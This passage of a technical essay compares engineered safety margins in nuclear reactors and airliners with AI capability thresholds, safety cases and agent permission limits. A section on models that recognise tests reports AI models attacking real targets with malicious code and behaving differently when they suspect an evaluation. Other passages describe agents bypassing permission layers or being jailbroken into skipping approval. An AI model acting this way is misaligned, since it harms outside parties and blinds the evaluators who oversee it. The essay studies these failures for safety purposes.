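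The same pressure can be more dangerous when a reactor is shut down, because the steel may be cooler and more brittle. If the pressure exceeds 2735 psig while the reactor is running, the template gives operators an hour to lower it and shut the reactor down. If the reactor is already shut down, they have five minutes to lower the pressure.

### Calculating a trip setting

Safety analysts first work out the analytical limit, the latest point at which protection can act and still keep the plant within its safety limits. They allow for instrument delays and the time the control rods take to fall. Their analysis normally leaves out the error of the installed instruments, so instrument engineers then calculate how far wrong a reading could be and place the trip setting at least that far short of the analytical limit.

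The analytical limit and the safety limit often apply to different quantities. An anonymous commenter in the NRC's *Response to Public Comments on Draft Regulatory Guide DG-1363* (2021) gave the example of a reactor that trips on coolant temperature, while its safety limit applies to a quantity that no sensor measures directly. The accident analysis connects the two limits.

Babcock & Wilcox's *Instrument Setpoint Methodology Topical Report* (2012) works through the instrument calculation for a sample pressure channel, meaning a sensor and the electronics that act on its signal. The company wrote it for mPower, a small reactor design. The analytical limit is 1047 psig, and the pressure can reach 892 psig in normal operation. The channel covers a span of 1,100 psi, and its possible errors are as follows:

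| Source of error | Share of span | psi |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor accuracy | 0.25% | 2.75 |
| Sensor drift between calibrations | 1.25% | 13.75 |
| Variations in power supply | 0.05% | 0.55 |
| Tolerance allowed when technicians set the sensor | 0.50% | 5.50 |
| Test equipment | 0.06% | 0.69 |
| Heat, humidity, radiation and vibration | 2.50% | 27.50 |
| Digital protection system | 0.10% | 1.10 |

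If every error reached its full size in the same direction, the total would be 51.8 psi. That is very unlikely if the errors are independent, so engineers square them, add the squares and take the square root:

√(2.75² + 13.75² + 0.55² + 5.50² + 0.69² + 27.50² + 1.10²) = 31.4 psi

The largest error dominates this sum. A sensor that never drifted would reduce the total only to 28.2 psi.

Subtracting 31.4 psi from the analytical limit gives 1015.6 psig, the highest acceptable trip setting. Babcock & Wilcox then subtract another 55 psi, based on engineering judgement, to cover rounding and the assumptions in the calculation. This puts the trip setting at 960.6 psig, 68.6 psi above normal operation. Judgement accounts for nearly two-thirds of the margin between the trip setting and the analytical limit, but it can only add to the calculated minimum of 31.4 psi.

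Technicians later test the channel to find the pressure at which it trips. For this test, the calculation leaves out errors from the power supply and the sensor's surroundings. The other errors in the table combine to 15.1 psi, so the channel should trip between 945.5 and 975.7 psig. The upper figure is the allowable value, and the operator must treat a channel that trips above it as out of service. Babcock & Wilcox applies the same rule below 945.5 psig, even though an early trip does not endanger the reactor, because an unexpectedly large change in either direction may mean the instrument is failing.

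In a 2014 draft guide, NRC staff accepted the square-root method only for errors that are statistically independent and either follow a normal distribution or are bounded by one. A bias is an error that always goes in the same direction, and engineers must add it in full.

Drift was harder to classify. Suppose a manufacturer states that a sensor drifts by up to 1% in six months, and the plant calibrates it once a year. The draft added the drift from the two six-month periods to get 2%, which allows for a sensor that keeps drifting the same way. Industry reviewers agreed that adding was usually preferable, but they asked the NRC not to rule out the square-root method, which gives 1.4% and assumes that each period's drift is unrelated to the last. They argued that adding can produce an excessively large figure when engineers extrapolate from a short period to a much longer one.

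A larger estimate of instrument uncertainty moves the trip setting further from danger, but it also widens the range of readings that technicians accept during a test, so a failing sensor may go unnoticed. The industry standard that the NRC now endorses therefore recommends larger estimates for the trip setting and smaller ones for the test.

Operators can also gain capacity by measuring more accurately. The NRC comments include a list of plants that installed a better flow meter and got permission to raise their power by up to 1.7%. In 2006, the LaSalle plant in Illinois asked to raise the limit on its cooling-water temperature from 100 °F to 101.5 °F, citing more precise thermometers. The NRC refused because LaSalle had not shown that the thermometers were accurate enough.

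### The dispute over 5% and 2.5%

The error range for such a calculation has to meet a standard called 95/95, which means engineers must be 95% confident that the range covers at least 95% of all errors of that kind. The confidence requirement makes the range wider when the sample is small. With unlimited data from a normal distribution, a range of 1.96 standard deviations either side of the average covers 95% of errors. With 100 measurements, the range has to extend about 2.2 standard deviations either side, and with ten, about 3.4.

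The NRC draft also reasoned that errors are equally likely to make a channel trip early or late, and that only late trips are dangerous. If 5% of errors fall outside the range, about half of those are in the late direction. A channel set one full range away from the analytical limit therefore has at most a 2.5% chance of tripping beyond it.

*Comments on Draft Regulatory Guide DG-1141* (Hutchins, 2014) contained objections from the Nuclear Energy Institute, which represents the US industry. The Institute argued that 95/95 describes the error around a setting and does not determine how far the setting should be from the analytical limit. The industry considered a 5% chance acceptable, and the NRC had already approved a method that used it, from the reactor maker GE Hitachi. The utility DTE added that counting only late trips reduces the multiplier from about 2 to 1.645.

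In the Babcock & Wilcox example, this change would reduce the allowance for error from 31.4 to 25.8 psi. The 5.6 psi difference is small compared with the 55 psi that the company added on judgement. It matters more at a plant that normally operates close to the trip setting, where a lower setting causes more unnecessary shutdowns.

The NRC never finalised the draft. A committee of the International Society of Automation revised the industry standard in 2018, and the NRC endorsed the revision without exceptions in *Setpoints for Safety-Related Instrumentation* (2021). The guide requires 95/95 for the individual errors and for their combination, but it does not set the acceptable chance of a late trip at either 5% or 2.5%. A senior NRC engineer formally disagreed and wanted a stricter criterion, but the agency decided that no change was necessary.

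The NRC defended the decision on the grounds that the criterion applies to each channel separately and a reactor has several. A Westinghouse plant typically has four channels for high pressure, and any two can trip the reactor, so it trips late only if at least three channels are late. If their errors are independent, a 5% chance of a late trip in each channel gives about a 1 in 2,000 chance for the reactor, and 2.5% gives about 1 in 16,000. But four sensors in the same hot room may all be wrong in the same direction, and heat was part of the largest error in the sample calculation. These figures also leave out broken equipment and faulty software.

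### Load and speed margins on aircraft

The 2.5 g limit on an airliner is its limit load, the greatest load that designers expect in service. The structure must carry this load without harmful permanent bending. It must also withstand the ultimate load, which is 1.5 times the limit load, or 3.75 g, for at least three seconds.

The factor of 1.5 dates from the 1930s and is based in large part on experience with the aeroplanes and aluminium alloys of the time. Engineers do not calculate it from error distributions for each new aircraft. It has to cover variations in materials and workmanship, errors in predicted loads and the occasional load above the limit, with no set share for each. Regulators still apply it strictly. When an A380 wing broke slightly below the required load in a 2006 ground test, Airbus had to strengthen the design.

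The speed margin is closer to a reactor calculation because it starts from an imagined accident. Under the US rule, designers assume that something upsets an airliner at its design cruising speed. The aircraft flies for 20 seconds on a path 7.5 degrees below its original one, and then the crew pull up at 1.5 g. The design dive speed must be high enough to cover the speed gained in the dive. It must also allow for gusts, instrument errors and differences between individual aircraft. The maximum operating speed cannot be higher than the design cruising speed.

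At high altitude, where the operating limit is set as a fraction of the speed of sound, the margin between that limit and the design dive speed must normally be at least Mach 0.07. An aircraft with an operating limit of Mach 0.82, such as the A320, would need a design dive speed of at least Mach 0.89. Designers can justify a smaller margin by analysing how automatic systems limit the overspeed, but never less than Mach 0.05. Envelope protection can therefore replace part of the margin, but some must remain in case the protection fails.

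### Capability thresholds for AI

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have published frameworks that link safeguards to capability thresholds. Each threshold describes something dangerous that a model might be able to do. When a model reaches a threshold, the company should generally have stronger safeguards in place before releasing it, and in some cases before continuing development.

In the October 2024 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, one threshold was the ability to significantly help people with a basic technical education make and use weapons of mass destruction. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has a similar threshold called High. A model reaches it in biology and chemistry if it gives novices meaningful help in creating a known threat. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework calls its thresholds critical capability levels. In the February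 2025 version, the first level for cyberattacks was the ability to cut the cost of a high-impact attack by a factor of ten or more.

Staff test for these abilities by giving the model hacking challenges or virology questions, or by watching people try to use it for a harmful task. They then judge from the results whether the model has the ability described in the threshold.

Anthropic's original policy, from September 2023, contained something close to a numerical margin. The company committed to testing its models after every fourfold increase in "effective compute", the computing power used in training, adjusted for improvements in method. It aimed to design tests that would give warning while a model's effective compute was still a factor of six below the dangerous level. A model that fell just short of the warning level at one test could have four times as much effective compute by the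 next. It would still be a factor of 1.5 below the dangerous level, and that remaining margin had to cover any ability the tests had missed.

This resembles the allowance for drift between calibrations, but the policy's only justification for the factor of six was that it was larger than the test interval. Nobody had measured how much more dangerous a model becomes when its effective compute grows sixfold. The October 2024 version kept the fourfold trigger for testing but relied on informal forecasts of how much results might improve before the next round of tests.

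In its first framework, from May 2024, Google DeepMind planned to run tests after every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of further refinement. The framework called for early-warning tests with an adequate safety buffer but did not say how large the buffer should be. In 2025, the company reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro had reached the alert level for cyberattacks but not the critical level, and that the company had sped up work on safeguards. A margin should allow this kind of early response, but outsiders could not tell how much of the margin was left.

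OpenAI's 2025 framework deals with missed abilities mainly by having testers try to approximate what a determined attacker could get out of the model. For instance, they use a version that rarely refuses requests.

Companies also leave a margin by acting before they are sure a model has crossed a threshold. In May 2025, Anthropic applied stronger safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it could no longer rule out that the model had reached the weapons threshold. OpenAI took a similar precaution for biological risks with ChatGPT agent that July. When Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026, it acknowledged that models had approached thresholds and that no one could say definitively whether they had crossed them. Acting early is sensible when measurement is this poor, but a regulator still cannot tell how large the margin is.

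### What a calculated margin would need

To calculate a margin as reactor engineers do, a developer would need to know how large the errors in its capability tests are. It can calculate the error due to chance in the choice of tasks. Suppose a model solves 60 of 100 hacking tasks. If the tasks are a random sample, the standard error is √(0.6 × 0.4 / 100), or about 5 percentage points, so a 95% range runs from about 50% to 70%. This range does not account for the possibility that better prompts or tools would let the same model solve 80.

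A sensor manufacturer can connect many sensors to a known pressure and record how far off each one is. AI developers have no equivalent of a known pressure, because nobody has a model whose true ability to help a novice build a weapon is established. They could retest older models with newer tools and record how far the scores rise, but they would have few models to compare, and the 95/95 standard requires a wide range when the sample is small. A new model trained by a different method also might not resemble the old ones.

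Tests tend to underestimate what a model can do, because testers are more likely to overlook an ability than to find one that does not exist. Reactor engineers would call this a bias and add it to the margin in full. Tests that use the same prompting method may miss the same ability, so their errors are not independent. Models also mostly improve between tests, so the resulting error grows mostly in one direction, as the more cautious treatment of drift assumes for instruments.

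The NRC guide offers a partial solution. When engineers have too little data for a 95/95 estimate, the standard it endorses requires them to use a bounding value and document their reasons. An AI developer could similarly state the largest gap it considers credible between test results and real ability, and give its evidence, so that anyone judging the envelope could challenge a specific number.

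The developer would also need to know how a test score relates to harm. In a small trial before the release of Claude Opus 4, people who planned how to acquire a biological weapon with the model's help scored about two and a half times as high as people who had only the internet. To turn this into an analytical limit, the developer would have to know how much a higher-scoring plan raises the chance of a successful attack. That depends on laboratory skill, access to materials and how many people try, and there have been few attacks to learn from. Reactor analysts, by contrast, can calculate how fast pressure rises after a fault and how that pressure affects steel.

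Developers could instead adopt a fixed safety factor by convention, as aviation did with its factor of 1.5. But aircraft engineers can measure loads and test wings to breaking point on the ground, and decades of service support the factor. A convention for AI would at first lack such support. It might still be better than an unstated margin, because people could revise it as evidence came in.

Limits on permissions are much easier to calculate. Suppose an agent maintains customer records, and staff have shown that they can restore 10,000 deleted records in a day. The permission layer allows at most 200 deletions a minute, and its count can be up to one minute out of date. If it blocks further deletions when the count reaches 9,800, the day's total cannot exceed 10,000, provided that every deletion passes through the layer and the block takes effect at once. The margin of 200 is the maximum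 rate multiplied by the maximum delay, so it would stay the same if the developer switched to a more capable model, as long as that model still could not get around the layer.

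## Showing before approval that the limits will hold

A margin is only useful if the equipment that enforces the limit works. The pressure trip cannot protect a reactor whose control rods jam, and a limit of 10,000 deletions a day does not restrain an agent that can bypass the permission layer. Regulators want evidence on these points before they approve a system, when nobody has much experience of running it.

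### Accidents on paper

Analysts calculate what would happen if a reactor's main coolant pipe broke, because nobody can test this by breaking the pipe on a working reactor. They assume the reactor is running at 102% of its licensed power when the pipe breaks. The extra 2% allows for error in measuring power, so plants with better flow meters could get permission to raise their output. They also assume the plant loses its connection to the grid, and under the traditional rules they set the heat from the shut-down fuel at 1.2 times the standard estimate.

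A computer model then tracks the temperature of the hottest fuel tube as the water escapes, the accumulators empty into the vessel and the emergency pumps refill it. Under a US rule from the 1970s, the tube must stay below 2,200 °F (about 1,200 °C). Above that temperature, the metal reacts quickly with steam and becomes brittle.

Under the single-failure criterion, the analysts must also assume that one piece of safety equipment fails, and they choose the failure that gives the worst result. They count everything that failure disables, so if a diesel generator does not start, the pumps it powers are lost too. Designers meet the criterion mainly by installing duplicate sets of equipment. The NRC's *Clarification of the Term "Operable" as It Applies to Single Failure Criterion* (1980) explained that LCOs preserve this protection by requiring all the duplicates to be in working order. While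 one is out for repair, an accident plus one more failure could leave the plant without enough working safety equipment. The NRC called the time allowed for the repair a temporary relaxation of the criterion.

If the calculations are right, the plant can survive every accident on the list, even with one additional failure. But the calculations give no probability, and they don't cover several independent failures at once or operators switching off working equipment. At Three Mile Island in 1979, a relief valve stuck open, and the operators cut back the emergency water because their instruments suggested the system was too full. At Fukushima in 2011, an earthquake cut the plant off from the grid. Then a tsunami more than twice as high as the designers had allowed for flooded the backup generators, and three reactors melted down.

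Probabilistic risk assessment covers some of these cases. Analysts list the events that could start an accident, trace what follows if each safeguard works or fails, and multiply the probabilities along every path that ends in core damage. The first large assessment, which Norman Rasmussen led for the NRC in 1975, found that small leaks and routine disturbances contributed more to the risk than the large pipe break that designers had focused on.

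The results depend heavily on how often safeguards fail together. Suppose a plant has two diesel generators, and each fails to start once in 50 attempts. If the failures are independent, both fail once in 2,500 attempts. If one failure in 20 has a cause that disables both, such as contaminated fuel, both fail about once in 700 attempts. Analysts have few shared failures to learn from, so this fraction is often the least certain number in the calculation.

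These analyses can also omit a cause altogether. The NRC uses a benchmark of one case of core damage per 10,000 years of reactor operation. By 2011 the world's power reactors had run for about 14,500 years, and at least five had suffered severe core damage, or roughly one per 3,000 years. The comparison is crude, because Chernobyl was a very different design and one tsunami caused three of the five cases.

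### Flying to the edge

Test pilots can fly an aircraft to the edge of its envelope and a little beyond. They stall it with the flaps in different positions and dive it at speeds that increase in small steps towards its design dive speed, while engineers watch for flutter.

Envelope protection made some of these tests impossible, because the standard rules required pilots to stall the aircraft and the software prevented this. When the existing rules do not suit a new feature, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) writes special conditions for that design, and its European counterpart, EASA, does the same. For the Airbus A350, the FAA had pilots pull the stick all the way back and hold it there, in straight flight and in turns, to show that the aircraft did not stall. The protection also had to work in gusts and with ice on the wings. Pilots then flew to higher angles of attack with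 the protection switched off or adjusted, so that the FAA could judge how the aircraft would behave without it.

Another special condition prevents the protection from being too strict. With the flaps up, the pilot must still be able to reach at least 2.5 g, since avoiding a mountain or another aircraft may require pulling up hard.

Flight tests provide good evidence about how an aircraft handles, but they are too short to provide much evidence about rare failures. The A350-900 flew about 2,600 hours of tests before certification. For a failure that would probably destroy the aircraft, regulators' guidance sets a target of about one per billion flight hours, which the rules call "extremely improbable".

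That target comes from a rough calculation. Airliners had suffered about one serious accident per million flight hours, and faults in aircraft systems caused about a tenth of them. Regulators wanted new designs to do no worse, so they allowed one serious accident from system faults per ten million hours. They then assumed, more or less arbitrarily, that an aircraft has about 100 possible catastrophic failures, and gave each one a hundredth of the allowance. They also ruled out any design in which a single failure could be catastrophic, however unlikely that failure was.

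Engineers can reach such figures for hardware by using redundant parts. If each of two hydraulic pumps fails once in 100,000 hours, and the failures are independent, both fail in the same hour about once in ten billion hours. This is harder for software because every copy of a program contains the same mistakes.

### Why testing cannot show one in a billion

Suppose a system fails with probability p in each trial, and the trials are independent. The chance of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. To be 95% confident that the true rate is below p, testers need so many clean trials that a system with rate p would have had at most a 5% chance of getting through them all:

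(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05

For small p this gives n ≈ 3/p, because the natural logarithm of 20 is about 3. At one in a billion per hour, n is 3 billion hours. A thousand aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year, would have to fly for a thousand years without a single failure. If a fault never appeared in the A350's 2,600 hours, that alone would show only that it occurs less than once in about 870 hours.

Two papers from 1993 explain why engineers cannot easily avoid this problem. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, by Butler and Finelli, considers a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. With ten copies on test at once, the first failure would take about 114,000 years on average.

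They also considered whether programmers could extrapolate from their progress in removing bugs. In one experiment, a program failed on 98% of inputs after the first repair and on 0.08% after the sixth. If the trend continued, the programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years.

Another idea is to have separate teams write three versions of a program and let the majority decide. If each version fails once in a million runs, and the failures are independent, the majority is wrong about three times in a trillion runs. But programmers tend to make mistakes on the same difficult cases. John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs and found far more shared failures than independence would predict. Without assuming independence, Butler and Finelli could say only that the probability of three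 such versions, running once a second, failing in a given hour was between zero and about 1%. Narrowing that range leads back to the original testing problem.

In *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini considered how confident an observer should be after testing a program. An observer who starts with no strong opinion and sees the program run for 1,000 hours without failing should give it only about an even chance of surviving another 1,000. The observer could finish a test of feasible length confident in a failure rate of one in a billion only by being nearly that confident at the start.

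Engineers can demonstrate more modest reliability targets. Ashmore (2014) argued in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* that they can quantify reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in every case. Programs that act rarely are also easier to test than a flight-control computer, which handles ten or more inputs a second. If a program receives one input a day and each input takes a tenth of a second to test, the testing time in Butler and Finelli's calculation falls to about 16 months.

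Since regulators cannot measure such rare software failures, they judge how the software was developed. The standard, DO-178C, sorts software into levels by the harm a failure could cause. At the highest level, the developer must meet 71 objectives, and someone independent must check 30 of them. Engineers trace the code back to written requirements, and testers show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself.

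Suppose a function pushes the nose down when the angle of attack is high, the flaps are up and the autopilot is off. Four tests are enough to meet that last requirement: one with all three conditions true, and three with a different condition false each time. The function would pass all four even if a broken sensor supplied its angle of attack in service. Certified flight software has a very good record, but DO-178C does not assign a failure rate to software that meets its objectives, so nobody can derive a rate of one in a billion from the certification documents.

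### MCAS on the 737 MAX

Boeing's Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) used those three conditions. The 737 MAX's engines were larger and mounted further forward than those on earlier 737s, which changed how the controls felt at high angles of attack. MCAS compensated by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down. It contributed to two crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, which killed 346 people.

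Boeing first designed MCAS for steep turns at high speed, which airline pilots rarely fly. It acted only if both the angle of attack and the load factor were high, and it could move the stabiliser by at most 0.6 degrees. Boeing rated an unwanted activation in normal flight as "major", two steps below catastrophic. In 2016, after flight tests revealed a similar handling problem at low speed, Boeing extended MCAS to cover it. The stabiliser has less effect at low speed, so Boeing raised the limit to 2.5 degrees. It also removed the load-factor condition. The aircraft had two angle-of-attack sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time, so one faulty sensor could now trigger it. MCAS could also act again five seconds after the pilot had corrected it.

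Boeing kept the "major" rating. Indonesia's accident investigators found that the simulator tests behind the rating had never included the full 2.5-degree stabiliser movement. The inspector general of the US Department of Transportation reported in 2020 that the FAA's flight-test staff knew about the larger limit, but that key certification engineers did not.

The rating also depended on Boeing's assumption that pilots would recognise the unwanted movement and counter it within about four seconds, which was in line with FAA guidance. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that Boeing had tested this by moving the stabiliser in a simulator, without simulating the sensor fault that might cause the movement. In a real aircraft, the same fault also shook the control column as a stall warning and set off alerts about airspeed and altitude. According to a 2020 report by the House transportation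 committee, one of Boeing's test pilots had taken more than ten seconds to respond to an MCAS activation in a simulator in 2012, and had judged the result catastrophic. Airline pilots knew less than the test pilot because Boeing, with the FAA's agreement, had left MCAS out of their manuals.

On Lion Air 610, the first flight that crashed, the left sensor read about 21 degrees too high. The captain countered MCAS more than 20 times before the crew lost control.

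The software had behaved as specified. Boeing's evidence covered only a weaker version of MCAS and pilots who faced one simple fault with no other alarms. A "catastrophic" rating would have ruled out the single-sensor design under the rule on single failures, whatever the sensor's failure rate. Boeing later changed MCAS to compare both sensors and to act only once each time the angle of attack becomes too high.

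### What a safety case for AI can claim

A developer's safety case usually consists of a claim about the system, evidence such as test results, and an argument that connects them. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, reviewed 112 studies and sorted the claims that a developer might make. These are the main kinds, with the weak point of each:

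| Claim | Example | Where it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute | The system is acceptably safe for summarising documents in approved offices | Someone has to define "acceptably safe" |
| Marginal | The new version is at least as safe as the last one | Nobody may have shown that the last one was safe |
| Limited by controls | The system can use only approved tools | The model may find a way round the controls |
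| Limited by the model itself | The model cannot work out information outside its approved knowledge | Testers may have missed an ability |
| Envelope-constrained | The system is safe inside a validated envelope and moves to a safe state if it leaves | The monitor may not notice, or the safe state may not be safe |

Marginal claims can miss risk that builds up over successive updates, although they are attractive because developers replace models so often. If each of ten updates makes a model 10% more likely to cause harm, and the tests are too coarse to detect each increase, the tenth version is about 2.6 times as likely to cause harm as the original.

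The envelope-constrained claim is closest to what a reactor operator has to show. A developer making it must show separately that the system is safe inside the envelope, that a monitor detects when it leaves, that the switch to a safe state happens in time, and that the safe state is safe in practice. For the safe state, Lee and colleagues suggest halting, reducing what the system does, or handing over to a person. A developer who chooses a handover needs evidence about how quickly people understand the situation and take control, rather than an assumed figure like Boeing's four seconds.

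Lee and colleagues found that many of the safety cases in the literature leave out details needed to check them. Studies often compare a system with a baseline without stating how safe the baseline is, or report attacks by testers without saying how much of the system those attacks covered. At most about 10% connect their claims to monitoring after release. This omission is serious for AI because developers discover many of a model's abilities after training, and a supplier may change a model without notifying the companies that build on it. Aircraft software, by contrast, stays fixed after certification until someone approves a change.

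### Counting clean runs of an agent

The 3/p rule is easier to meet for AI agents than for airliners, because a developer can run many copies at once. To show that the agent that maintains customer records makes an unauthorised deletion in fewer than one task in 10,000, its developer needs about 30,000 test tasks without one. If each task lasts ten minutes and 500 copies run in parallel, the test takes ten hours. Checking the results by hand, at five minutes a task, would take 2,500 hours of work, but software could probably check for something as definite as a deletion. If one unauthorised deletion occurs, the developer needs about 47,000 tasks in total, with no second one, to make the same claim.

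Whether one in 10,000 is good enough depends on how much people use the agent. At a million tasks a day, that rate would allow 100 unauthorised deletions a day. To show a rate of no more than one a day on average, the developer would need 3 million tasks without an unauthorised deletion, which is expensive but conceivable.

The calculation assumes that the test tasks are independent and that they come from the same mix as real use. Test designers can easily break the first assumption. If they make 30,000 tasks by writing 300 variations on each of 100 scenarios, and the agent's failures depend mostly on the scenario, they have closer to 100 independent trials. A test with no failures would then show only that the failure rate is below about 3%.

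The second assumption fails when users adapt. Suppose some odd wording makes the agent skip the approval step, and one request in ten million contains it. The 30,000 tests will almost certainly miss it. Once someone posts the wording online, thousands of people can copy it, and an attacker will use it every time. The failure rate then rises enormously, even though the agent has not changed. Aircraft designers can underestimate how bad the weather will be, but weather is not directed at an aircraft's weak points. Every copy of the model also has the same weights, so wording that works on one copy will probably work on the rest, much as contaminated fuel disables both diesel generators.

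### Models that recognise a test

Unlike a pump, an AI model may behave differently when it is being tested, because it can sometimes detect the test from its surroundings.

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, tested the hacking skills of Anthropic's Mythos 5 with internet access. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs. In the worst case, it tried to get malicious code into a real software project.

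AISI then recreated this kind of situation in simulation, with 100 scenarios and eight models. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reports how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the exercise. Mythos 5 did so in 60% of runs. The rate was 0.3% for Mythos 5.1 and zero for Opus 5.5, both later Anthropic models.

This would not prove to a regulator that the later models are safer, because those models also suspected much more often, in their written reasoning, that they were in a test of alignment. Järviniemi and colleagues could not tell how much of the improvement came from better alignment and how much from recognising the test. Written reasoning may also not show everything a model can recognise. Mythos 5 raised the possibility of an alignment test in only 2% of runs, but when researchers asked it afterwards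 what the exercise was for, it identified a test of alignment 45% of the time.

A model that recognizes a test can also look worse than it is. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra tried to deliver malicious code in 32% of runs, but in 89% it stated that its tools were returning made-up results. It might have acted differently if it had believed the targets were real. This explanation is weaker for Mythos 5. In a separate replay of the original incident, the researchers added up to 16 pieces of information suggesting that the target was a real person with no part in the exercise, and the model still attacked in every sample.

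The difficulty of the test also matters. GPT-5.5 never attempted delivery in the 100 scenarios, but according to its reasoning, this was mainly because of practical obstacles rather than because an attack would be harmful or out of bounds. It might well attack where the obstacles are lower.

Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when a model says its surroundings are simulated. Runs without bad behaviour are harder to use. If a model behaved well because it suspected a test, the run doesn't show how it behaves when it suspects nothing, and the developer may have no reliable way to exclude such runs. Even if every run counted, 300 without bad behaviour would show only that the rate of bad behaviour is below 1%.

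### Proofs about the software around a model

UK AISI concluded in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) that a test environment must prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected. The parts that prevent harm are mostly ordinary software, for which a developer can sometimes replace testing with mathematical proof.

Such proofs used to take experts years. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026), by researchers from Anthropic and the company Theorem, describes how the AI model Claude proved security properties in the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* reports that the proofs cover 239 small test programs that feed data to the libraries, and show that each program exits normally, with no crash or memory error,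 for any input under 64 megabytes. The proofs apply to a mathematical model of one type of processor running Linux.

Within those bounds, a proof covers every input, so the developer does not need a representative sample. Testing could not provide a useful one, because a 64-megabyte file contains about 500 million bits and the number of possible files has more than 150 million digits. With a proof, an attacker could find a bad input only outside the bounds.

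For an agent, the developer would most naturally prove a property of the permission layer. For example, the developer might prove that the layer never carries out more than 10,000 deletions in a day, whatever requests the model sends and in whatever order. The proof would hold regardless of what the model was trying to do or whether it had recognised a test.

Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, warn against reading too much into a checked proof. They work at Runtime Verification, a firm that specialises in such proofs. In their example, Boris Cherny, who leads Anthropic's coding agent, had a model translate Anthropic's software kit for building agents into formal languages, which led to 16 sets of bug fixes, including fixes for timing errors. They consider this an excellent way to find bugs, but point out that it does not establish that the code is correct, because a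 proof applies only to the mathematical model of the software and the properties someone chose to specify. As proofs become easier to produce, the hard part becomes choosing the right properties and assumptions.

MCAS shows what can go wrong with that choice. Boeing could have proved that the software met its requirements, and the aircraft would still have crashed. Similarly, the proof about deletions would assume that the layer is the only route to the database. An agent that found an administrator's password in an old file could delete any number of records without invalidating the proof.

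Nobody has a comparable proof about the behaviour of a large AI model. Researchers have verified some properties of small neural networks, but the largest models have many billions of weights. The main obstacle may be that a rule such as "never helps someone commit fraud" has no exact meaning that a computer can check, unlike "never writes outside its own memory". A developer can therefore prove what the permission layer will allow, but has to rely on tests and judgement to show that the model cannot get round it.

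## Enforcing the limits automatically

A pressure surge or a stall can develop faster than a person can respond, so reactors and fly-by-wire aircraft enforce the most urgent limits automatically. A reactor's protection system stops the chain reaction. An airliner cannot stop in mid-air, so its computers must keep it flying while restricting what the pilot can command.

### How a reactor trips

Engineers call a rapid shutdown of the reactor a trip. The NRC's *Westinghouse Technology Systems Manual*, a training text, traces the signal from the sensors to the control rods. For high coolant pressure, with a trip setting of 2385 psig, the steps are as follows:

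1. Four sensors measure the pressure. Each has its own channel, with an electronic switch that compares the reading with 2385 psig.
2. When a reading reaches the setting, that channel's switch turns its output off. This releases a relay in each of two separate sets of logic circuits, called train A and train B.
3. Once any two of the four channels have switched off, each train cuts the current to a coil that has been holding a circuit breaker closed.
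4. The two breakers sit one after the other on the power supply to the rod drives. If either opens, the drives let go of the rods, which fall into the core.

A Westinghouse reactor typically has 40 to 60 rod assemblies, according to the *Westinghouse RPS System Description*, and they all drop together.

Each step works by switching something off, so a failed power supply, which the NRC manual describes as the most likely failure, pushes the system towards a shutdown. This works because gravity moves the rods, but emergency pumps need electricity, so the logic has to switch relays on to start them.

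The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Nuclear Energy Activist Toolkit #11* gives two reasons for having several channels. Technicians can test the equipment while the reactor runs, and one faulty sensor does not shut the plant down needlessly. Designers still have to decide how many channels must agree. Suppose each channel has a 1% chance of missing a real pressure rise and a 1% chance of reporting a false one, and the channels fail independently:

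| Channels needed for a trip | Chance of missing a real rise | Chance of a false trip |
|---|---|---|
| Any one of four | 1 in 100 million | 1 in 25 |
| Any two of four | 1 in 250,000 | 1 in 1,700 |
| All four | 1 in 25 | 1 in 100 million |

Requiring two of four channels to agree before the reactor trips makes both missed trips and false trips unlikely. Technicians normally set a channel to its tripped state while testing it, so any one of the other three can shut the reactor down. They can bypass one of the two breakers to test it, but if they try to bypass both, an interlock opens both bypasses and the reactor trips.

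To keep failures independent, designers give each channel its own power supply, cable route and equipment rack. They also separate the protection system from the ordinary control system, which runs the heaters and sprays that keep the pressure steady. The control system uses some of the protection system's sensor readings, but it receives them through isolation amplifiers, which pass signals in only one direction, so a short circuit on the control side does not affect the protection channel.

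A shared sensor is still a weak point. If it reads too low, the control system may raise the actual pressure while the channel that depends on that sensor does not detect the rise. The design must withstand this failure and one more independent failure. In a four-channel design, two channels still work after both failures, which is just enough for a trip.

Failure of the protection system contributes only 6.3% of the estimated risk of core damage at the Surry plant in Virginia and 1.3% at Sequoyah in Tennessee. But if the system never worked, the estimated risk would be 1,300 times as high at Surry and 450 times as high at Sequoyah.

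In February 1983, both of a reactor's trip breakers, which had been poorly maintained, failed to open after an automatic shutdown signal at the Salem plant in New Jersey. Operators shut the reactor down by hand about half a minute later, using a switch that also powered a second coil to force the breakers open. The NRC then required the automatic system to power the second coil too. The breakers can now open either when the first coil loses power or when the second receives it.

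### The A320's hard limits

The A320's computers follow a set of rules called normal law when all the necessary equipment works. In flight, moving the sidestick forwards or backwards requests a load factor rather than a particular elevator position, and the computers move the elevators to achieve it within these limits:

| Quantity | Limit in normal law |
|---|---|
| Load factor | −1 g to 2.5 g with flaps and slats retracted; 0 g to 2 g with them extended |
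| Pitch | 30 degrees nose-up, less at low speed or with full flaps; 15 degrees nose-down |
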